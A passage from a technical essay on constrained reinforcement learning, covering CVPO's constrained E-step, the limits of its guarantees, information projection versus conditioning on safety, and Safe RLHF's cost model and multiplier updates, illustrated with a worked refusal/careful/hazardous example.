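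Learning improved substantially when Song and colleagues discarded the half of each batch with the lowest advantages. They justify this within the inference framework, where the invented observation is now that the policy improved. They are free to set the probability of that observation to zero for the bottom half. Any transformation that preserves the ranking of actions would be equally legitimate.

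But the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a batch from the running example holds two refusals, three careful answers and five hazardous ones. The top half consists entirely of hazardous answers, so the M-step fits the policy only to those, and only its trust region keeps the probabilities of the other responses from falling toward zero.

The same two steps work with whole chains of reasoning in place of single actions, as in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

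### Adding a cost limit to the E-step

Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, keeps this structure but changes the E-step. It requires q to belong to a feasible family, the set of all distributions over actions whose expected discounted cost is below the limit d. Safety enters only through this restriction on q, so the E-step infers which feasible actions probably led to success. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) instead adds a second yes-or-no variable for whether the constraints hold.

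With Q_r for the value of an action in reward and Q_c for its value in cost, the new E-step is

maximize E[Q_r(s, a)] under q, subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ d and KL(q ‖ π) ≤ κ

With the values held fixed, this problem is convex if q is a free list of probabilities rather than the output of a network. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older method, solves a similar problem directly for the network's weights, which requires approximations. Liu and colleagues attribute CPO's poor performance on costs to these approximations.

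To find the solution, we charge λ for each unit of cost and η for each unit of divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to q(a | s) to zero gives

Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a) − η log(q(a | s) / π(a | s)) = constant

and therefore

q(a | s) = π(a | s) exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η) / Z(s)

The two multipliers minimize a dual function of two variables:

g(η, λ) = λd + ηκ + η E[log Σ π(a | s) exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η)]

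The function's slope with respect to λ is d minus the average cost of q. If the average cost exceeds the limit d, the function falls as λ rises, so minimizing it raises λ until the average cost meets the limit.

In the running example, with κ = 0.1 and a cost limit of 0, the solution is λ = 0.67 and η = 1.23.

| Distribution | Refusal | Careful | Hazardous | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
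| Current policy | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| MPO target | 6.2% | 25.1% | 68.6% | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| CVPO target | 11.6% | 51.2% | 37.2% | 2.14 | 0 |

The constrained target refuses less often than the current policy, although refusals are the safest response. With this penalty weight on cost, a careful answer has a net score of 2.67, a hazardous answer 1.65 and a refusal 1.35, so shifting probability toward careful answers meets the cost limit with the least loss of reward.

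In Liu and colleagues' experiments, each E-step used 300 states from stored experience and 32 sampled actions per state. A standard numerical solver found a single pair of multipliers for the whole batch. They also considered a separate pair for each state, but this would take more computation and be more sensitive to errors in the values.

### When the multipliers exist and are unique

The closed form depends on Slater's condition, which here requires some distribution to be under the cost limit and within κ of the current policy. The running example starts slightly over the cost limit, and the nearest distribution that meets it has a divergence of about 0.015 from the current policy. With κ = 0.01, no allowed distribution would meet the limit, and λ would grow without bound. Liu and colleagues recommend a large κ in the E-step (they used 0.1) and a much smaller trust region in the M-step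 (they used 0.001).

A very large κ causes a different problem. In the example, if κ is above 0.40, the best target is two careful answers for every hazardous one, and the KL limit no longer affects it. The temperature then falls to zero, and the formula divides by it. Yan (2026) extends the method to machines that choose both a mode and a continuous setting in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, and makes a positive temperature an explicit condition of the theorem. In practice, Yan keeps both multipliers between fixed bounds.

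Liu and colleagues also prove that the best pair of multipliers is unique under three conditions:

- Neither Q_r nor Q_c is the same for every action. If all actions cost the same, no reweighting can change the average cost.
- Q_r is not a constant multiple of Q_c.
- λ is finite, which Slater's condition ensures.

Their proof requires slightly more than the middle condition states, because the dual also has a flat direction if reward equals a multiple of cost plus a constant. They expect such cases to be rare, and exact ones surely are. Approximate cases are easier to imagine, because the most rewarding actions are often the most dangerous. When the relationship between reward and cost is nearly linear, very different pairs of multipliers fit almost equally well, and a small error in the values can change λ a lot.

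### The M-step ignores cost

CVPO's M-step is the same as MPO's and doesn't include the cost, so the new policy may violate the safety constraint even though the target satisfies it.

If the policy were a table of probabilities rather than a network, the M-step's solution would be a weighted average of the current policy and the target. With ε = 0.025, the policy in the running example moves about halfway to the target. It then gives hazardous answers 43.6% of the time, and its average cost is 0.15, still over the limit of 0. Further rounds bring the cost down towards the limit.

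If the current policy had already been under the limit, any such average would have been under it too. This holds only for tabular policies and single-step episodes. A network can fail to match a distribution on the line between the two, and its error can raise the cost.

### The E-step looks one action ahead

Q_c predicts the cost as if the agent took one action from q and then went back to the old policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge the same shortcut for rewards and call theirs a partial E-step. For costs, the shortcut means that the E-step limits only the predicted cost, which can be badly wrong when the agent keeps choosing actions from q.

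For example, an agent might face the same choice at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99. A shortcut earns extra reward and has a cost of 1, while the normal route has no cost. An agent that takes the shortcut with probability p has an expected discounted cost of 100p. Suppose the current policy takes it 10% of the time, for a cost of 10, and the limit is 10.5. If the agent took the shortcut with probability q for one step and then returned to the current policy, its cost would be q + 0.99 × 10, or 9.9 + q, which is within the limit for any q up to 0.6. With κ = 0.1, the KL limit stops the target at q = 25.7%, for a predicted cost of 10.2. But an agent that took the shortcut with that probability at every step would have a cost of 25.7, well above the limit.

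The small trust region in the M-step prevents most of the damage. With ε = 0.001, the policy moves only to 11.4%, and its cost is 11.4, slightly over the limit.

The average over states is also approximate, because it runs over stored experience, much of it from older policies that visited different states. Liu and colleagues must also convert a per-episode limit into a limit on discounted cost, which they do by assuming that violations are equally likely at every step. For an episode of 300 steps, a limit of 20 violations becomes a discounted limit of about 6.3. A policy whose violations cluster at the end of an episode would therefore look safer than it is. Yan accounts for such errors more explicitly by giving the E-step its own threshold, separate from the true limit, so that a developer can leave a margin.

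None of this affects a language model that writes one response and stops. The total expected cost is then just the cost of that response, so the constraint on the target is as accurate as the cost scores.

### What the guarantees are worth

Liu and colleagues prove three main propositions about the updates. Proposition 1 is that the evidence lower bound never falls from one round to the next, provided that Slater's condition holds in both rounds. The bound is the target's reward minus the target's divergence from the policy, so it can rise without the policy itself earning more reward. The proof also assumes that the partial E-step maximizes the whole bound, which is true for one-step episodes but not in general. Yan proves the more modest result that the update improves a score whose values, multipliers and state distribution stay fixed during the round.

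Proposition 2 limits the cost after an update. If the old policy was feasible, then

C(π_new) ≤ d + δ × [(1 − γ) + γ√(2ε)] / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount. To get δ, take one action from the new policy instead of the old one, find how much this changes the expected cost in each state, and keep the largest change. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the fraction is about 543. In the shortcut example, δ is 0.014 and the bound is 18, compared with an actual cost of 11.4 and a limit of 10.5. The agent's cost can never exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound says nothing at all once δ passes about 0.165.

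With γ = 0, the fraction is 1, so the average cost can exceed the limit by at most the largest change in any single state. This bound is true but nearly tautological, and it no longer includes the trust region.

I find it more troubling that the proof never uses the E-step. It assumes only a feasible old policy and a small update, so it also covers a small update designed to raise costs. The proposition therefore doesn't explain what keeps costs low in CVPO. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound resembles an existing one for CPO.

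In Proposition 3, Liu and colleagues argue that if ε is smaller than κ, the old feasible policy is still within reach after an M-step, however bad, so the next E-step is certain to find a feasible target. They extend this to two bad updates in a row for Gaussian policies, if ε is less than an eighth of κ.

The argument relies on the old policy's true cost, which is feasible, but the next E-step uses a one-step prediction of that cost based on the new policy's values. In the shortcut example, with ε a hundredth of κ, the policy's use of the shortcut has risen from 10% to 11.4%. In the next round, even an agent that avoided the shortcut for one step would have a predicted cost of 0.99 × 11.4 = 11.3, above the limit of 10.5. No target is feasible, although the old policy is nearby and has a true cost of 10. λ then rises as far as the solver allows, the target almost never takes the shortcut,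 and the next M-step returns the policy to about 10%. So the agent recovers and its cost hovers around the limit, but the proposition doesn't prove this. The proposition does hold for one-step episodes, where this problem doesn't arise.

### The robot experiments

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated tasks. In one, a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle and receives a cost of 1 whenever it leaves a safe zone. In two others, a simple point robot or a car has to reach a series of buttons without hitting fixed obstacles or pressing the wrong button. The last two add moving obstacles. The team repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, and shortened the episodes and kept some layouts fixed to make training faster.

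Three of the baselines were off-policy, like CVPO. Each added a multiplier, adjusted during training, to SAC, DDPG or TD3. The on-policy baselines were CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, the last two of which also use multipliers. An ordinary TRPO agent with no safety constraint showed how much reward was available.

CVPO stayed within the cost limit more reliably than the off-policy baselines, and its reward was about as high as the unconstrained agent's. It reached a given reward with 100 to 1,000 times fewer total violations during training.

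That ratio reflects data reuse more than the inference approach. On-policy methods discard their experience after each update, so they need far more episodes to learn the same thing, and each extra episode is another chance to violate the safety constraint. CVPO also outperformed the off-policy baselines, which are a fairer comparison because they used the same network sizes and the same rule for learning costs, and differed mainly in how they updated the policy.

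The comparison with CPO may also favor Liu and colleagues' method too much. CPO failed to meet the limit in the tasks with buttons, which they attributed to its approximations. According to FSRL, a later open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, such failures occur because many papers relied on a weak implementation of CPO, and a better one with suitable settings meets the limit in most tasks.

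Liu and colleagues also removed the trust region from the M-step. Without it, the agent broke the cost limit in the car task with moving obstacles and earned little reward in two other tasks. The network had overfit to the latest batch of targets.

In the last fifth of training, even the upper quartile of CVPO's costs was below the limit, which is more than the method requires. Liu and colleagues infer that CVPO satisfies the constraint in each state rather than only on average, because the E-step computes a separate target distribution for each sampled state.

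I don't think this follows. All the states in a batch share one pair of multipliers, and the limit applies to their average, so one state can exceed it if another is far enough below it. Their plots show costs per episode, which would look the same if the policy were only cautious overall.

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) imposed a limit in each state. They trained a network to output a separate multiplier for every state and used MPO to update the policy. They wanted a walking robot to hold a steady speed, and a limit on the average would have let it alternate between too fast and too slow.

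### Whether CVPO avoids the trouble with multipliers

The usual way to handle a cost limit is to adjust λ while the policy learns, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The policy and λ therefore keep changing in response to each other. For a fixed policy, the best λ is infinite if the policy is over the limit and zero if it is under, so the result depends heavily on how fast λ moves. On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues claim that with CVPO "there is no inaccurate dual variable optimization".

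CVPO still has a multiplier on cost, λ, and adds a second one on divergence. Within one E-step the values are fixed and the dual is convex, so a solver can run to convergence on both multipliers instead of taking a single step on λ. The solver also sets λ using the predicted cost of the target, which changes smoothly with λ, rather than the cost of a policy that hasn't yet adjusted to the last change in λ. This removes the step size and the lag, which are both sources of instability.

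Even this advantage depends on the implementation. By default, the FSRL version of CVPO takes a single gradient step on the multipliers per update, with a learning rate of 0.02 and a ceiling of 20. A λ that starts at zero would need more than thirty updates to reach 0.67, the value in the running example, so the step size matters again. The library's developers report that their version trains five times faster than the original, presumably in part because it skips the full solve.

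Solving the dual exactly does not correct errors in the estimated cost values. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that cost estimates need to be more accurate than reward estimates. Reward estimates are useful if they rank actions correctly, but the algorithm compares cost estimates with a threshold, so their absolute values must be right. A small error near the threshold can push λ in the wrong direction.

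The errors don't average out, either, because an algorithm that looks for low-cost actions tends to pick those whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose that each cost estimate in CVPO has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The target's weights favour actions with negative errors, and across many actions the target's true average cost exceeds the estimate by λs²/η. With the multipliers from the running example and s = 0.5, the estimated cost would be exactly at the limit, but the true cost would be 0.14 above it.

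Wu and colleagues adjust λ in the conventional way but make the cost estimates pessimistic. They train several cost networks and use the average estimate plus a margin that grows with the spread of the estimates. They also add a term that damps oscillations. On two standard sets of robot tasks, with six seeds each, their method learned much faster from limited data than CVPO and the other off-policy baselines.

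They also ran a test on an advertising platform, where a policy bids for 47,244 advertisers and should give each a target return on investment. In the third and fourth weeks, CVPO brought in payments of 25 and 51 in normalized units and missed the return target in about 21% of cases. Their own method brought in 209 and 226 and missed it in about 18%. They had every reason to tune their own method well, but the results do suggest that better cost estimates can matter more than a better way of solving for λ.

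Few other independent tests of CVPO exist. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) both compare many methods, but neither includes CVPO. This may be because nearly all the methods they compare are on-policy.

Yan's extension adds a check to the original method. After computing the target from estimated values, it tests whether the target satisfies both limits to within a tolerance. If not, it skips the M-step and keeps the old policy. This guards against a failed optimization, but the check uses the same cost estimates as the optimization, so it would not detect an underestimated cost. In simulated tasks with three cost limits, Yan reports a better balance of reward and cost than competing methods for such machines. Removing the cost term from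 the weights showed that much of the control over costs came from that term.

### One policy for many thresholds

A developer may not know the right cost limit in advance, or may want a stricter one in some settings. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends CVPO to a policy that takes the limit as an extra input. A self-driving car could then use a lower cost limit in town than on an empty motorway, without retraining.

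The E-step is well suited to training one policy for many safety limits. Given the values, a new limit changes only one number in the dual, so the solver can compute a target for each limit. The M-step then trains one network to imitate all the targets. Yao and colleagues say that training such a policy is difficult with methods that adjust λ during training, but Bohez and colleagues had already done it in 2019, using a network that output a multiplier for each state and limit.

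It is harder to estimate values for limits under which no agent has acted. Yao and colleagues assume that each value is the inner product of two learned vectors, the first depending on the state and action and the second on the limit. If the second vector changes smoothly with the limit, they can interpolate it for new limits. They prove a bound on the resulting excess cost, which shrinks as training includes more limits.

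Yao and colleagues trained on cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested on thirteen limits from 10 to 70, in five tasks with simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots. They measured the average amount by which the cost exceeded the limit. Their method had the lowest average excess in four of the five tasks, with values from 0.23 to 3.13 across all five. On the four-legged robot, a simple blend of separately trained TRPO-Lag policies had an average excess of 0.22, compared with 3.13 for their method, but earned about 5% less reward. They left this task out of a later comparison with the same baseline, in which their method had an average excess of 0.69 and the blend 16.72.

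They also removed each half of the method in turn. In the drone version of the circle task, the average excess rose from 0.32 to 2.36 without the conditioned E-step and M-step, and to 8.67 without the special value estimates. Removing the value estimates harmed safety more in four of the five tasks. Expectation-maximization helped, but accurate cost estimates seem to have mattered more, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

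## Conditioning on safety compared with bounding the average cost

CVPO chooses its target from the distributions whose average cost is under a limit, and Liu and colleagues call this step inference. The same word also covers two simpler ways to make a reward-trained model safer. A developer can condition on the response being safe, or can treat a low cost as soft evidence, with a fixed λ that sets its strength. All three methods start from the reward posterior and make hazardous answers rarer, but by very different amounts. In the running example, with β = 1 and a cost limit of 0, the results are:

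| Distribution | Refusal | Careful | Hazardous | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward posterior | 1.6% | 17.8% | 80.6% | 2.77 | 1.40 |
| Conditioned on safety | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% | 1.83 | −1.08 |
| Soft evidence, λ = 1 | 16.7% | 68.0% | 15.3% | 1.82 | −0.71 |
| Average cost limit, λ = 0.637 | 9.3% | 54.3% | 36.4% | 2.18 | 0 |

The last distribution meets its limit exactly, but more than a third of its responses are hazardous. It is also the only one of the three that doesn't come from Bayes' rule.

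### Conditioning on a safe response

Conditioning gives every safe response a likelihood of 1 and every unsafe response a likelihood of 0. If a cost of zero or less counts as safe, Bayes' rule gives

q(y | x) = π*(y | x) × 1[c(x, y) ≤ 0] / P(safe | x)

where π* is the reward posterior and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the reward posterior gives a safe response 19.4% of the time. Dividing 1.6% and 17.8% by 19.4% gives 8.3% and 91.7%. Careful answers were about 11 times as common as refusals before the update, and they still are, because knowing that a response is safe gives no information about which safe response it is. The size of the cost makes no difference either. A response with a cost of 0.1 disappears just as completely as one with a cost of 2.

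Korbak and colleagues' example of banning curse words is conditioning of this kind. Their paper mistakenly sets the indicator to 1 for texts that contain a curse. Taken literally, this would produce a model that always curses, but their next sentence makes it clear that they meant the opposite.

In practice, a developer conditions on a classifier's output rather than on safety itself. Suppose the classifier rejects 90% of hazardous answers and no safe ones. The reward posterior produces so many hazardous answers that the ones the classifier misses would make up 29% of the remaining responses. If the same classifier filtered the reference model, they would make up 9%. The zero in the table therefore requires a perfect classifier. With an imperfect one, the share of hazardous answers that remains depends on how often the model produced them before filtering.

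### Soft evidence with a fixed λ

Soft evidence replaces the yes-or-no likelihood with a graded one:

q(y | x) ∝ π*(y | x) exp(−λc(x, y) / β)

The safety observation is invented, like the optimality variable, and we can again picture it as a filter. At λ = 1, with the costs shifted so that the lowest is zero, the filter keeps every refusal, 37% of careful answers and 2% of hazardous ones. When we apply it to the reward posterior, 16.7% of the responses it keeps are refusals, 68.0% are careful answers and 15.3% are hazardous ones.

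This is also the posterior for the combined score r − λc, so ordinary training with a KL penalty on that score has the same target. The developer fixes λ in advance, and the average cost depends on that choice. The average cost is −0.71 here, but the same λ could give an average above zero for another prompt.

Raising λ makes the soft-evidence update favour the response with the lowest cost more strongly, so at λ = 5 the model would refuse 93% of the time. The update approaches conditioning on safety only if the cost is 1 for every unsafe response and 0 for every safe one, because then all safe responses have the same likelihood.

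### The closest distribution within the limit

The third operation is an information projection, which Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, defines as the member of a convex set of distributions with the smallest KL divergence from a given starting point. For a limit on average cost, the projection of the reward posterior solves

minimize KL(q ‖ π*) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0 under q

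This is the constrained E-step for a model that writes a single response. The same distribution also maximizes the RLHF objective within the limit, because that objective rises only when the divergence from π* falls. In the same example, CVPO's target had 37.2% hazardous answers, compared with 36.4% here, because its temperature was 1.23, set by a limit on divergence, while β here is 1.

Csiszar shows that a projection under constraints on averages has an exponential form. In this case it is π* exp(−λc/β), rescaled, which is the same formula as for soft evidence. The difference is that λ is now the solution to an equation. The reward posterior's unscaled weights are 0.2, 2.22 and 10.04, so the average cost is zero when

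−0.4e^(2λ) − 2.22e^λ + 20.09e^(−2λ) = 0

which gives λ = 0.637. Hazardous answers then add 0.73 to the average cost, and the safe responses subtract the same amount.

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for each response that doesn't depend on the prior, and the projection has none. The same limit multiplies the odds of a careful answer against a hazardous one by 6.8 if we start from the reward posterior, but by 1.35 if we start from the reference model, whose average cost is only 0.3. If the starting distribution already meets the limit, nothing changes. There is also no event to condition on, because a single response can be safe or unsafe, but an average cost of zero is a property of a distribution. Once we know that λ is 0.637, we could describe the result as a Bayesian update on soft evidence of that strength, but we would have chosen the strength to get that result.

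In Csiszar's geometry, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, and the projection is the permitted distribution nearest to the reward posterior. The conditioned distribution also meets the limit, but its divergence from the reward posterior is 1.64, compared with 0.48 for the projection. Minimizing the divergence preserves as much of the reward posterior as the limit allows, and the reward posterior puts most of its probability on hazardous answers.

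Conditioning is also a projection, onto the smaller set of distributions that assign no probability to unsafe responses. A developer could instead cap how often unsafe responses occur. With a cap of 5%, the projection gives 7.9% refusals, 87.1% careful answers and 5% hazardous ones. This projection follows Jeffrey's rule, which sets the probability of each group of outcomes and keeps the proportions within each group. Grünwald and Halpern note in *Updating Probabilities* that Jeffrey's rule and ordinary conditioning are both special cases of minimizing KL divergence.

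### Posterior regularization

Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, put such a projection inside expectation-maximization. Their E-step replaces the model's posterior over hidden labels with the closest distribution whose average features stay within given bounds. The M-step is unchanged.

In one of their examples, a model labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, and every sentence should contain at least one verb. They impose this "only in expectation" for computational reasons, and acknowledge that a labelling without a verb can still have a positive probability. To guarantee a verb in every labelling, each word's label would have to depend on whether a verb appears anywhere else, which would destroy the structure that makes the model fast. The average number of verbs is a sum of separate contributions from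 each word, so constraining it preserves that structure. A language model with a cost model gains no such advantage, because the cost model scores the complete response under either kind of constraint.

Ganchev and colleagues also relate posterior regularization to Bayesian inference. They discuss a method by Liang and colleagues that treats the bound as a noisy measurement of the actual features and seeks the posterior given that measurement. This posterior is usually intractable to compute, but two approximations turn the method into posterior regularization. One is variational, and the other uses Jensen's inequality to apply the measurement to the average features instead of the actual ones.

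In the running example, suppose the measurement shows, without error, that the response's cost is at most 0. The exact posterior then contains no hazardous answers, and the variational approximation doesn't change this if q can be any distribution. The second approximation, which applies the measurement to the average cost instead, raises the share of hazardous answers from 0% to 36.4%. This approximation does less damage when the features are totals over a large body of text, because their actual and average values may be close, but the two can be far apart for a single response.

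### Generation with distributional control

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applies both kinds of constraint to a language model. A pointwise constraint applies to every text, such as a requirement that each one be about sports. A distributional constraint applies to the whole collection, such as a requirement that half of the texts mention a female character. Both fix the average of some feature. In a pointwise constraint, a text scores 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the average must be exactly 1, so every text must have the feature.

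Their target is the distribution closest to the original model that satisfies all the constraints. If all the constraints are pointwise, this is the original model conditioned on satisfying them. Distributional constraints add exponential weights, as in the projection above. The features can also be real-valued scores, so fixing the average cost would be a distributional constraint.

To find the weights, Khalifa and colleagues sampled texts from the original model and adjusted λ until the reweighted averages matched the desired values. They then trained a network to imitate the target. This was 2020, and their model was GPT-2. A version fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. They set a target of 50% and reached about 36%. In another experiment they set targets for four professions at once:

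| Profession | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | 10–11% | 40% | 32% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

They also combined the two kinds of constraint by requiring that all biographies be of scientists and half be of women. Of the trained model's outputs, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

In 17 further experiments that used only pointwise constraints, on particular words, topics and tones, the average success rate was still below 100% after 30,000 training steps. Conditioning removes the unwanted texts from the target, but the trained network can still produce them. Ordinary reward training with a KL penalty, as in Ziegler and colleagues, satisfied the constraints slightly more often but produced much less varied text. When the network was trained this way to write very positive text,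 two sentences made up nearly 8,000 of its 10,000 samples.

A distributional constraint suits a goal like balancing gender across biographies, because no single biography of a man is a problem. A hazardous answer does harm regardless of the model's other answers, so a pointwise constraint fits better.

### Conditioning on a sample average

The best argument for calling the projection inference comes from the theory of large deviations, which studies how improbable averages arise. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, show that the projection is the limit of ordinary conditioning on the average of a large sample. Suppose we draw a batch of responses independently from the reward posterior and learn only that their average cost is at most 0. If we use Bayes' rule to condition on this fact, the distribution of the first response approaches the projection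 as the batch grows. Vasicek (1980), in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers*, proves a similar result for a finite set of outcomes, as in the running example.

| Responses in the batch | Chance that their average cost is at most 0 | Hazardous share if it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 32.9% |
| Limit of large batches | 0% | 36.4% |

Conditioning on a batch's average cost is the same as conditioning on safety when the batch has one response, and approaches bounding the average cost as the batch grows. In a batch of two, a hazardous answer can appear only alongside a refusal whose cost offsets that of the answer. In large batches, this dependence between individual responses weakens. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) calls this the Gibbs conditioning principle, under which the samples behave like independent draws from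 the projection.

This argument justifies the exponential formula as a description of a typical member of a large batch that happened to have a low average cost. It doesn't directly apply to a user who asks once and receives a single response.

The argument also assumes that somebody has observed the average, whereas a developer imposes it. A bound derived in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) puts the probability of observing that average in a batch of n responses at no more than exp(−0.48n), which is less than one in 10²⁰ for 100 responses.

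Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle in which the projection gives the wrong answer for a single case. A soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost in a region with four equally likely quadrants, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's area. Intuitively, this shouldn't affect the probability that she is in Blue territory. But minimizing KL divergence raises that probability from 50% to 53%, and any odds other than even would also raise it.

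Judy would therefore know before the message arrived that her probability of being in Blue territory could rise but never fall. This is impossible under Bayes' rule, because her present probability must equal the average of her possible probabilities after the message. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, argue that simple conditioning can handle the case and agrees with intuition. They use a larger model that includes what headquarters might have said, and the probability of Blue stays at 50%. Grünwald and Halpern also cite a proof that no such larger model makes conditioning agree with the projection.

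We can see where the extra 3% comes from by imagining that many soldiers land at random and those in Red territory happen to split 3 to 1. Such a split is more likely if fewer soldiers landed in Red, so a randomly chosen soldier is more likely to be in Blue. This reasoning is sound for a group of soldiers, but the information Judy received isn't about a group.

A deployed language model writes millions of responses, so a developer who is responsible for their total cost has a practical reason to limit the average. This reason holds whether or not the resulting update counts as inference.

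## Safe RLHF, which trains a separate cost model

Training under a cost limit requires a way to measure the cost. A simulator can do this for a robot's violations but not for the harm in a paragraph, so Dai and colleagues fit a second network, the cost model, to human judgments of harm. They then train the language model under a limit on that network's average score. They describe Safe RLHF as the first combination of constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF.

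### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Crowdworkers first check each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, financial crime, privacy violations and self-harm. They label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

People find it hard to judge a response both helpful and harmful, so the researchers wrote two annotation guides with examples. An annotation firm tested about 200 candidates, and 70 passed. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they ranked the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The improvement is modest, and plenty of disagreement remains under either scheme, given that two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

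### A cost model with a fixed zero

The reward model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the helpfulness rankings. The cost model uses the harmlessness rankings, and gives the more harmful response the higher score. Because rankings can't determine where zero lies, its loss has a second term that uses the safety labels:

−E[log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂))] − E[log σ(s₁c(x, y₁)) + log σ(s₂c(x, y₂))]

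Here y₁ is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. Dai and colleagues justify the second term by imagining a virtual response on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labeling a response unsafe then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than the virtual one, which has probability σ(c) under the Bradley-Terry formula.

In the running example, the costs of −2, −1 and +2 imply that crowdworkers would label 12% of refusals, 27% of careful answers and 88% of hazardous answers as unsafe. If every cost were 0.3 lower, the percentages would be 9%, 21% and 85%, so we can tell from the labels which set of costs is right.

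Dai and colleagues also fitted a cost model to the rankings alone. It predicted 69.5% of rankings and 55.4% of safety labels correctly, compared with 74.47% and 95.62% for the full model in the first round. They found that its scores for safe and unsafe responses overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them, so moving the zero point would not fix the low accuracy on labels. One likely reason for the overlap is that each ranking compares two responses to the same prompt, so the rankings don't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. In the second and third rounds, the full model's accuracy on safety labels dropped to about 85%.

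Rankings also give little information about whether either response is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset, and found that the response labeled safer was still unsafe in 82.2% of them.

As a side effect, the second term turns the cost into something like the log-odds that a crowdworker would label the response unsafe, so the cost partly measures how sure people are. A blatant insult could receive a higher cost than a subtle but dangerous instruction. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, extended the labels to 19 categories and three levels of severity. The dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs.

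### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues state their goal as a per-response constraint:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response

They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and train under a limit on the average instead:

E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

In this formula, d is an offset and the limit is −d. A positive d leaves a margin by forcing the average cost below zero. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. In the running example, lowering the limit from 0 to −1 cuts the share of hazardous answers from 36.4% to 7.4% and raises the share of refusals from 9.3% to 22.2%. Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but the control is indirect because very different shares of harmful responses can produce the same average cost.

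*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the per-response problem has a simple solution in theory, which is the reward posterior conditioned on safety. Training a network to reach it is difficult because, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, the network would have to keep the cost of every possible response below zero.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier

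Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier λ. The policy update uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one step can change the probability of each token. An extra term trains the model on ordinary instruction-following examples to prevent a loss of quality. The multiplier then changes according to a moving average of the cost:

log λ_new = log λ + αλ(E[c(x, y)] + d)

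The learning rate α was 0.01 in the first round, and λ began at 1. Because λ appears on the right-hand side of its own update rule, it rises faster than it falls. If the average cost stayed 1 above the limit, λ would double from 1 to 2 in about 50 updates and double again in about 25 more. If the cost stayed 1 below the limit, λ would take about 100 updates to halve and another 200 to halve again.

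The KL penalty differs from the textbook version. Dai and colleagues subtract it from the reward, add it to the cost, and divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, which gives

(E[r(x, y)] − λE[c(x, y)]) / (1 + λ) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

In units of reward, the weight on staying close to the reference model is therefore β(1 + λ), which grows with λ. In the running example, this version meets a limit of 0 at λ = 0.74 instead of 0.637. It refuses 15.1% of the time instead of 9.3%, and its average reward is 2.08 instead of 2.18. It also can't meet some strict limits, because no value of λ brings the average cost below −1.54, even though constant refusal has an average cost of −2. The 2023 preprint by Dai and colleagues reports the same results with a formula that makes the KL penalty half as strong, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

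Safe RLHF is a primal-dual method, which alternates gradient steps on the policy and the multiplier. It never computes a target distribution for the policy to imitate. Its success would support using separate cost models and cost limits, but it wouldn't show whether the constrained expectation-maximization update works for language models.

### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B

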